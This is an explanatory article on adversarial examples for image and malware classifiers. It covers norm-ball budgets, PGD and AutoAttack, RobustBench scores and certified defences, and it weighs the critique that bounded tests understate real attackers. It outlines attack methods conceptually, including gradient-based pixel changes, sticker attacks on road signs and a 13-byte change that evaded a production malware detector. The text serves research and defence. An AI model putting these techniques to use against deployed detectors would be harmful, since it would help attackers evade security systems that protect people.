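# Unrestricted adversarial examples: why robustness tests confined to small norm balls can understate risk

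## What a norm ball is and what a robustness score measures

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Spam worded to get past a filter fits this definition, as does a disguise that defeats a face-recognition camera. Research on image classifiers has mostly used the term more narrowly, for a picture that the model classifies correctly until an attacker changes its pixel values by an amount too small for people to notice or care about. Robustness tests, which measure how well a model withstands attack, have mostly searched for these small changes. Unrestricted attacks have no limit on the size of the change, and since 2018 researchers have debated whether tests that omit them understate the risk.

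Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started this line of work with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make the network misclassify them. The changes were tiny. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although the photographs looked to a person just like the originals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to how nearly linear these networks are. If an output is close to a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values, thousands of small changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the output.

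### Measuring a change

The input to an image classifier is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually running from 0 to 255. Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 200, 120, 40 and 90. An attacker adds 4 to the first, subtracts 4 from the second, leaves the third alone and adds 7 to the fourth. The change, for which the usual symbol is δ, is (+4, −4, 0, +7). A norm turns such a list into a single size, and most of the literature uses one of these:

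- l0 counts the numbers that changed, here 3.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line length, here √(16 + 16 + 0 + 49) = √81 = 9.
- l∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, here 7.

Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count unchanged, but people usually call it one. "lp" stands for any member of the family.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Its radius, ε, is called the budget. With an l∞ budget of 8, the attacker may change every pixel at once by up to 8 levels, so the change above fits. Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. If the attacker instead brightens only the third pixel, by 60 levels, the l0 size falls to 1, but the l2 and l∞ sizes both rise to 60, far over the budget.

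The difference grows with the size of the picture. Researchers run most of these tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Its two usual budgets are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Neither ball contains the other, because shifting every number by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, while a shift of 0.5 in a single number stays within the l2 budget but is about sixteen times the l∞ budget.

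### Searching the ball

A bounded attack must stay inside such a ball. The attacker works with the loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and tries to solve this problem for a picture x with label y and a model with weights θ:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Here the size is fixed, and the attacker looks for the most damaging change of that size or less. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. Despite the name, the attacker climbs. One step against an l∞ ball is

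next x = Π( current x + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π means "return to the nearest point in the ball".

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, an attacker altering the four-pixel image might reach (207, 116, 41, 83) after a random start and a few steps. This differs from the original by (+7, −4, +1, −7). The sign of the gradient at each pixel gives the direction in which the loss rises. If the signs are (+, −, −, −), the next step leads to (209, 114, 39, 81). The first and last pixels are now 9 levels from their original values, which is outside the ball, so the attacker moves each back to the limit and gets (208, 114, 39, 82). The attacker then computes a new gradient there and repeats the process. With an l2 ball, the attacker instead brings an image back by shrinking the whole change by a single factor until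 its length equals ε.

The faster method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single gradient step, as large as the budget permits. PGD takes many small steps because the gradient changes along the way, but it can still end at a local maximum below the highest loss possible within the budget. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

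All this assumes an attacker who can read the model's weights. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted inputs, and the attacker's knowledge can noticeably change the measured accuracy. In one test, a seven-step attack left a CIFAR-10 model with 50.0% accuracy when the attacker used the model's own gradients, and with 64.2% when the attacker had to build the altered pictures against a separately trained copy.

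### The score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a specified attack on each. For n test pictures,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1{ f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ }

where f is the model's answer, δᵢ is the change that the attack produced for picture i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A picture that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as wrong.

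RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), its strongest CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in l∞ has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 75.28% robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the model misclassifies 640 without an attack and another 1,832 under attack, and it still classifies 7,528 correctly. The mean robust accuracy of the 98 models in that category is 53.44%.

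Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the score is an average over test pictures, not a worst-case guarantee. For each picture on which the attack succeeded, the attacker has an altered copy that will keep working as long as the model stays the same. An attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose one of those, so a score of 75% does not mean that an attack will fail three times in four.

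The measured score also depends on how δᵢ is chosen. Ideally, δᵢ would be the most damaging change anywhere in the ball, but finding that change is in general computationally intractable (NP-hard), so testers use whatever change their attack finds. An attack can miss a damaging change that exists, so the measured score is at least as high as the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. With the same budget for each attack, it scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

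Some published robustness scores have been far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts the model as fooled on a picture if any one of them succeeds. Of the 49 models in their main comparison, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below their published figures. The score for a defence by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and the score for one by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to zero. A model from Mądry's group lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

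A robustness score can be too high simply because of rounding. If a model assigns the correct label a probability very close to 1, the slope of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and an attack that relies on the slope cannot make progress. A model by Atzmon and colleagues classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its accuracy was still 79.67% under an improved version of PGD with the usual loss. The same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs reduced accuracy to 41.16%, which shows that the first search had missed many adversarial examples.

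Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a robustness score is wrong. Mądry and colleagues mention a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban of 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could reach that score against a competent attacker. Gilmer and colleagues also treat a higher score against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one as a warning sign, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

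### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. A model trained this way is called a hardened model. Mądry and colleagues pose the task as a min-max problem in which an attacker makes the loss on each picture as large as the ball permits, and the trainer picks the weights θ that minimize the average of those losses. In each round, the trainer first holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on a batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures under their original labels. The attack used in training must be strong enough, since networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same answer to every picture. Hardening also lowered accuracy on unaltered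 pictures. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% after hardening. Bunzel compared 96 hardened CIFAR-10 models with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design and found a mean drop in accuracy of 7.59 points.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, base their proofs on the structure of a common type of network, which is exactly linear within some region around each input. Inside that region, simple geometry gives the distance to the nearest change of answer, so the answer must hold at least out to that distance or to the region's edge, whichever comes first. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound, and the two are sometimes close. For one model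 by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the proven figure at an l∞ budget of 0.3 is 93.32% and AutoAttack's is 93.96%, so the true figure lies within that narrow range. On CIFAR-10 with large budgets, however, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified models could not yet compete with hardened ones. A proof also covers only the norm and budget it specifies. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper reports that a certificate for one lp ball does not guarantee robustness in another, which is why they trained for two norms together and derived guarantees for the norms in between. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, object that lp certificates may mean little for other kinds of change, such as the blur-like alterations they generate under a different norm.

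### Where the label comes from

To compute robust accuracy, the tester compares the model's answer for the altered picture with yᵢ, the label of the original picture. Nobody checks that the altered picture still shows the same kind of object. Szegedy and colleagues originally justified this by arguing that a small enough change cannot turn one kind of object into another. If that holds throughout the ball, the tester can treat membership in the ball as a substitute for "looks the same to a person" and reuse the original label without checking.

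Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. They used the l∞ ball as a natural version of that and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. Kazemi and colleagues describe the usual practice as keeping the radius small enough that people do not notice the change. Norms follow human perception only loosely, however, and a large ball can contain pictures whose correct label has changed. Norm balls are still extremely convenient, because moving an altered picture back into an l2 or l∞ ball takes a one-line calculation, and a re-test on the scale of Croce and Hein's produces hundreds of thousands of altered pictures that nobody has to label. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could list well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it by at most ε in some lp norm.

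## The view that small norm balls are the right problem to solve first

Defenders of bounded tests do not claim that real attackers stay inside a norm ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the restriction "highly limited" in the same paragraph where they recommend working with it. One of the nine authors, Ian Goodfellow, had also co-written Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 critique of norm-ball research. Carlini and colleagues defend the ball as a useful exercise because researchers can state the problem exactly, and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Other researchers have since built on this defense to make a stronger case that the norm-ball problem should be solved first.

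### A necessary condition

Suppose a real attacker may alter a photograph in any way that leaves its subject recognizable, and suppose every picture in the ball meets that test. Then the real attacker can do anything a bounded attacker can do, and more. It follows that

true robust accuracy against the real attacker ≤ true robust accuracy inside the ball

An attacker who isn't confined to the norm ball can still use every perturbation inside it, so a model with 70% robust accuracy inside the ball cannot exceed 70% against this attacker. A model that scores zero inside the ball would also score zero here, so no stronger attack is needed to test it. But a model's real accuracy may be far below this ceiling, because the attacker can also make changes outside the ball. This is why *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any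 Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient.

Carlini and colleagues need the "almost certainly" in their version, because a model could fail the bounded test and still withstand a sticker on a road sign. Someone who places a sticker cannot change every pixel of the camera's picture by 8 levels, so the ball contains changes that this attacker cannot make. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, acknowledge the complaint that the bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers ignore the budget, and also too strong, because they seldom control the whole input.

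Mangal and colleagues, who give the fullest defence of small norm balls, also offer a reason to care about them that does not depend on attackers. They compare two image classifiers that both recognize dogs. One relies on the dog itself, while the other relies on the presence of a tennis ball and so labels a cat with a tennis ball a dog. The second model has learned the wrong concept, even if it usually gets the right answer. If a tiny pixel change that means nothing to a person flips a model's answer, that is evidence of the same fault, because the model must be relying on something irrelevant to the concept. On this view, a failure inside the norm ball is a defect even if no one exploits it.

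### What an exact goal makes possible

An exact budget makes clear what would refute a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, such a claim is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a defence's designers claim robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, a critic has to find a change within that limit that makes the model fail. An attack that breaks the model under some other norm would be worth publishing, but it would not contradict the claim.

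Many such claims have failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, but had not taken them far enough. Having an exact goal did not prevent these errors, but it made them possible to expose. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame these failures on researchers' narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers. They add that critics often broke defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

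A computer can also run the search without human help, which matters most for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search aimed at the worst case might find it directly.

Testers can also use the budget to check their own attack. As they raise it, the attack should succeed more often, and with no limit it should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. If a defence still seems to hold with no limit, Schwinn and colleagues note, it is probably interfering with how the attack works rather than making the model robust.

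Finally, a precisely defined set of inputs allows proofs. Mangal and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which a certifier, a program that checks robustness, has proved that the answer is the same throughout the ball. They then show that no bounded attacker can push accuracy below this share. Write F for the model and F* for the correct labelling. For any picture x that counts towards the share, and any change δ within the budget,

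F(x + δ) = F(x) = F*(x) = F*(x + δ)

The certifier proved the first equality. The second holds because the model was right about the original picture. The third is the assumption that the correct label does not change inside the ball. Together they mean that the model is also right about the altered picture, whatever attack produced it. New attacks cannot lower this figure, which is why Mangal and colleagues see certification as a way out of the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. A deployed system can also run the certifier on each input and decline to answer when the check fails.

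One way to certify a model uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit K on how much any of its output scores can change per unit of distance. If the winning class leads every other class by m, then over a distance d its score can fall by at most Kd and a rival's can rise by at most Kd, so no rival can overtake it at any distance below m/(2K). With a lead of 5 and K = 2, the classification can't change at any distance below 1.25. The calculation is quick, but the certified distance is small if K is large, so the designers have to keep K small during training. Mangal and colleagues consider this the most promising approach. Certifying an ordinary hardened model afterwards is much slower. They cite leading methods that can need up to five minutes per picture on a small network and finish for at most 80% of pictures.

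Certification has not yet met these hopes in practice. Schwinn and colleagues report that most methods either could not handle large datasets or added a lot of computation, and that a wide gap remains between the robustness certifiers can prove and the robustness measured with attacks. Mangal and colleagues reply that, in theory, a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify all at once, provided that images with different labels are far enough apart.

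They also doubt that anyone can write a general definition of "looks like the same thing" that a proof could use. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker could try to fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second network would be worthless. Some changes outside a pixel ball can still be described exactly. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, but the angle is a single number that researchers can bound instead. Mangal and colleagues call lp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness partly because methods developed for pixels carry over to such cases.

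### The leaderboard

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench so that researchers could compare defences under the same conditions. Each leaderboard fixes the dataset, the norm and the budget, and the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The maintainers run the attack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures.

The attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning for each model. It runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed:

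1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size tries to raise the usual loss.
2. The same search runs again with a scale-independent loss, which avoids the rounding problem.
3. An attack called FAB aims for particular wrong classes and looks for the smallest change that reaches each one.
4. Square Attack works without gradients, so it can succeed where a model's gradients are misleading.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. In Croce and colleagues' experience, these features often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard but prefer that to inflated scores. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so it flags results that look unreliable, and outside researchers can submit stronger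 attacks. The leaderboard lists each model's lowest accuracy under any attack as "best known".

That correction changes which model comes first. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the strongest CIFAR-10 model is its AutoAttack score. The model, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to an existing hardened network, and an attack that used a substitute for that operation when computing gradients cut the score to 73.10%. In the copy of the leaderboard dated 2 April 2026, RobustBench therefore puts the original network first, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. The best entry from each year at an l∞ budget of 8/255 is as follows:

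| Year of publication | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is the best evidence for the view that an exact problem lets a field make progress and measure it. The normally trained model on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and zero under attack, so hardening has achieved a great deal. It also lowers ordinary accuracy less than it used to, although the top model is still 5.8 points below the 99.50% that Bunzel gives for the best classifier without adversarial training. Nearly 22 of the 30 points gained in robustness came by 2020, and the list contains no entry published after 2024. The leading model needed 300 million synthetic training images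 and still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures under attack.

Models do less well on harder data. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred categories instead of ten. Its best entry in early April 2026 had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on unaltered pictures. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories, and its usual l∞ budget is 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record robust accuracy of 38.61% on ImageNet, with 74.36% on unaltered photographs. By mid-2024 the highest AutoAttack score was 59.64%, from a MeanSparse model. A tailored attack partly undid MeanSparse's results on CIFAR-10, but the underlying ImageNet network had already scored 59.56% without the technique. Bunzel puts the mean accuracy of the ten most robust ImageNet models on unaltered photographs at 77.94%. Across all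 30 models in that group, the means are 73.12% on unaltered photographs and 46.69% under attack.

### From "unsolved" to "too early"

Rando and colleagues write mainly about language models, for which researchers have no input bound comparable to a small norm ball, but their argument starts from images. They write that robustness to small lp changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though the goal was clear and the attacks were strong. If researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems, they warn, "we have little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges". They recommend that work meant to advance scientific understanding focus on sub-problems that researchers can define formally and measure.

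They still see value in demonstrating attacks on poorly defined problems when the possible harm is clear and immediate, and ask only that each paper state whether it aims at practical security or scientific understanding. Schwinn and colleagues likewise present measurable sub-problems as a complement to broader assessment. Neither paper goes so far as to conclude that it is too early to look outside the ball. That conclusion also doesn't follow from robustness inside the ball being a necessary condition, because working first on one necessary part of a solution may not bring the rest any closer.

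The case for solving small norm balls first depends partly on how well defences built for the ball work elsewhere. Suppose model A scores 70% inside the ball and 10% against a freer attacker, while model B scores 60% and 40%. In both cases the score inside the ball is an upper limit on the score against the freer attacker, as it should be. But A ranks first on a leaderboard of bounded scores, so a designer who follows the leaderboard will copy the model that does worse against the freer attacker. Bounded scores are a good guide to wider robustness only if the two tend to rise together.

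The evidence on whether robustness carries over from one norm to another is mixed. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that a defence designed for one kind of change gives no guarantee against others and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them. They also proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must trade robustness to one kind of change against robustness to another. However, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained models to resist only l∞ changes and found that small adjustments to the network design and training improved robustness to l1 and l2 changes even more than to l∞ changes. (The l1 size of a change is the sum of the individual changes, ignoring their signs.) Real networks may therefore have plenty of room to improve despite the trade-off proved in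 the simple setting. But l1 and l2 changes belong to the lp family, so Singh and colleagues' result is weak evidence about an attacker who rotates a photograph or makes a new one.

The argument has a more serious problem if the correct label changes somewhere inside the ball, because robustness there is then no longer necessary. Suppose a picture shows a 3, and a change within the budget makes it look like an 8 to everyone. A perfect classifier would label the original 3 and the changed picture 8. The test would count the second label as an error because it reuses the original label. A model that output 3 both times would pass, and a certifier could prove that its output never changes inside the ball. The third equality in Mangal and colleagues' chain would then be false. Researchers have looked for such cases with invariance attacks, which change what a picture shows without changing the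 model's output.

Defenders of small norm balls, like Szegedy and colleagues before them, rely on a small budget (the maximum size of an allowed change) to keep an altered picture from showing something different. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that pictures with different labels are at least twice the budget apart, so the balls around them do not overlap. That evidence concerns distances between pictures already in a dataset. An attacker's altered picture is usually not in the dataset, and people have to look at it to find out what it shows.

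## The view that evaluation should start from what attackers can do

In a July 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues start from products and services that somebody has a reason to attack, ask which inputs that person could submit, and only then consider what a test should search. Researchers who test norm balls do the reverse, first choosing a set of inputs that a computer can search and then asking which attackers it describes. Gilmer and colleagues criticise defence papers that claim to improve security but allow the attacker only small changes to a given input. They exempt some earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion, and they do not object to studies of small changes if those studies make no claim about security.

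### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "action space" for the set of inputs available to an attacker. This set depends on whether the attacker chooses the starting input and on what constraints the submitted input must meet.

| Action space | Starting input | Condition on the submitted input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
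| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It keeps the original's content, such as a particular person | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | Face-recognition blacklist with guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Spam and malware |
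| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past software that compares it with the copyrighted broadcast. The match must stay watchable, but the copy doesn't have to pass for the original. Viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen, and pirates already use both. A person who posts a compromising picture to harass someone also has to keep the victim clearly visible, but the people who see that picture are neither helping the attacker nor trying to stop the attack.

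In the blacklist example, a site's cameras compare every face with a database of banned people. Guards watch for suspicious behaviour but do not know the banned faces. Any banned person can try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves the face mostly visible and looks like a real person. The disguised face does not have to be close to an original picture, because the guards have not seen the person undisguised. Without the guards, attackers could wear anything, and the attack would be unconstrained.

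A spammer can write an advertisement from scratch, and a malware author can submit any program that does the intended damage. Someone who steals a phone that unlocks by face can hold anything up to the camera. The thief may need materials and skill to make a convincing mask, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately because these limits can apply in any of the five action spaces.

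### Invisibility and the one-pixel shift

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer. But an attacker who cannot find an undetectable change can still make a visible one or start from a different input. A test that permits only undetectable changes does not cover those attacks.

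*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) deals with a setting where visibility may matter more. Six American election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote how much noise would go unnoticed. They chose an l∞ level of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The vote gives testers a better-founded budget for this setting, but it does not show that attackers would give up if they couldn't find an unnoticeable change.

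Norm balls would be a poor test even of an attacker who had to stay invisible, because they exclude many changes that people hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole picture by one pixel. Take a greyscale picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, black on the left and white on the right, with a vertical edge 200 pixels long between the two. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns 200 white pixels black. Each of them changes by 1 and the rest stay the same, so the sizes of the change are

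l∞ = 1

l2 = √(200 × 1²) ≈ 14.1

The shift is about 32 times the usual l∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. It is also large in l2. If the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and an attacker changes every pixel by the full 8/255, the change has an l2 length of only about 7.0, half that of the shift. A person would struggle to notice the shift, and small shifts and rotations do fool some classifiers, yet a bounded attack may not try it.

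A larger ball does not solve this. An l∞ ball with a radius of 1 contains every possible picture on this scale, including pictures of different things. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a set of images by Wang and Bovik that all lie at the same l2 distance from one photograph, though some look much more like it than others.

### The stop sign and the easiest attack

Papers on small changes often cite the danger that someone will alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues consider what a person who wanted cars to crash at a junction would actually do, given that this person has no need to be subtle. In a well-known attack, Evtimov and colleagues made plainly visible changes to a sign, which count as small only under a loose l0 limit. Such an attack takes effort and expertise, and it may fail against a car whose model the attacker has never seen. It would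 be easier to put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle.

Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Self-driving car designers have to deal with those cases whatever the sign classifier does. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

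Tests on real cars later supported their doubts about altered signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car, and tried them on four commercial car models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car, sign and the academic model used to design the stickers. The attack failed on every run in 28 combinations and worked on all three runs in the other two, both against the stop-sign reader of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the stickers were used against a model they weren't designed on.

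Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had driven past it. A single detection would therefore defeat a sticker attack, so the stickers would have to hide the sign throughout the approach. This memory would not help with a sign already lying on the ground when the car arrived.

Network security offers similar evidence that attackers prefer simple methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder having used gradients to evade detection. But fooling the model is sometimes the easiest route. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the model that Gmail used to identify a file's type and send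 the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model's weights, so standard gradient methods worked. Changing 13 bytes of a malware file fooled the model in 90% of cases, and the researchers showed that files altered this way could get past Gmail's whole detection system. The usual alternative, disguising the malicious code itself, takes far more work. Google has since deployed a defence that limits a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes to a 20% success rate.

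Thirteen bytes is a small change, but Nasr and colleagues explain why limiting how many bytes an attacker may change would make little sense for malware. People decide what a picture shows and may notice heavy noise in it, but a file is malware if it does harm when it runs, however many bytes the attacker has changed. The researchers counted bytes only to gauge how hard the attack was and to compare defences.

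### Why a bounded test can understate risk

The critics' main argument can be stated exactly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a function that scores each change, together with a threshold that the score may not exceed. A norm ball is the case where the function is a norm and the threshold is ε. Any such rule gives a set of permitted inputs for each test picture xᵢ. Let A(xᵢ) be the set that the test searches and B(xᵢ) the set open to the real attacker. If yᵢ is the correct label and f the model, the worst-case error over A is

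E(A) = (1/n) · Σ max { 1{ f(x′) ≠ yᵢ } : x′ in A(xᵢ) }

The maximum equals 1 if any input in the set fools the model and 0 if none does, so E(A) is the share of pictures that an ideal attacker could exploit. E(B) is the same quantity for the larger set. If A(xᵢ) lies within B(xᵢ) for every picture, then

E(A) ≤ E(B)

because any input in A that fools the model is also in B. This is the inequality behind the defenders' claim that robustness inside the ball is necessary, in terms of error instead of accuracy. The critics draw a different conclusion from it: a bounded test can understate the risk from the real attacker but cannot overstate it.

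The inequality doesn't show how large the gap is, but Gilmer and colleagues found a case where it was very large. They took the hardened MNIST model from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken within its l∞ budget of 0.3, and let an attacker change the background of each picture by any amount. The attacker could not change any pixel within two steps of a bright one, so the digit stayed readable. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model or its training data, drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A norm ball large enough to include the pictures with altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits, so Gilmer and colleagues thought better norm-ball defences were unlikely to stop the background attack.

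### When the ball contains impossible inputs

The inequality requires that the attacker could submit any input in the ball and that yᵢ is still its correct label. For photographs, only the label is in doubt, because any grid of pixel values makes a picture, but in many other kinds of data some inputs cannot exist.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives the example of network traffic records, in which some numbers determine others. Suppose a record lists 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack that raises each number by 1% produces 10.1 packets, 5,050 bytes and an average of 505. No computer can send a tenth of a packet, and 5,050 divided by 10.1 is 500, not 505. If the model errs on this record, the test counts a failure that no attacker could cause. Because the norm ball includes records that no attacker could produce, a test confined to it can overstate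 the risk.

Testers could simply discard the impossible records, but then they may miss real weaknesses. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, wrote the rules that valid records obey as inequalities of the form g(x) ≤ b. They counted an attack as successful only if the model erred and the altered record satisfied every rule. They compared PGD, which ignores the rules, with a method of their own that adds a growing penalty for each rule it breaks. With the same l2 budget of 0.4 for both, the success rates were:

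| Data | PGD | Attack that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical-device traffic | 12.6% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution system | 1.0% | 25.6% |

A tester who ran only PGD and discarded the invalid results would have rated the loan model perfectly robust, although nearly half the applications tested (45.2%) had a valid adversarial version within this budget. Even that figure was too low, because a competing method called MoEvA2 reached 69.4% on the loan data with a larger search. The figures for the two water systems depend on a weaker notion of validity, because Nishad and colleagues inferred a linear rule from normal sensor readings instead of using the plants' known physical laws.

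For malware, the attacker's set consists of every version of a program that still does its damage. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may catch all of these versions, so an attacker may be unable to evade it even without a norm limit. Testers also need to check that an altered program still works. According to *DroidBreaker* (2026), none of the earlier attacks on Android malware detectors that it reviewed included a reliable check for this, so their published success rates were too high.

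Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran both kinds of attack on a detector that converts Windows programs into images and classifies the images. PGD changed the pixels directly, whether or not the result corresponded to a working program. MalGuise edited the program itself, rerouting some of its function calls through added instructions that don't change what it does. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time. The PGD attacker could read the model's weights while the MalGuise attacker saw only its scores, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the requirement for a working program. Against a different detector, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time.

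Li and colleagues also hardened the detector by training six versions of it against PGD. The best version, trained at an l∞ budget of 8/255, cut PGD's success rate at that budget from 100% to 12.1%. MalGuise's success rate was 12.9% before hardening and ranged from 10.2% to 15.0% against the six versions, with no consistent improvement. The rate varied more from month to month than it did across the versions. A designer who relied on the PGD score would have reported a large gain in security that did not extend to attackers who edit programs.

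### Attackers who change nothing

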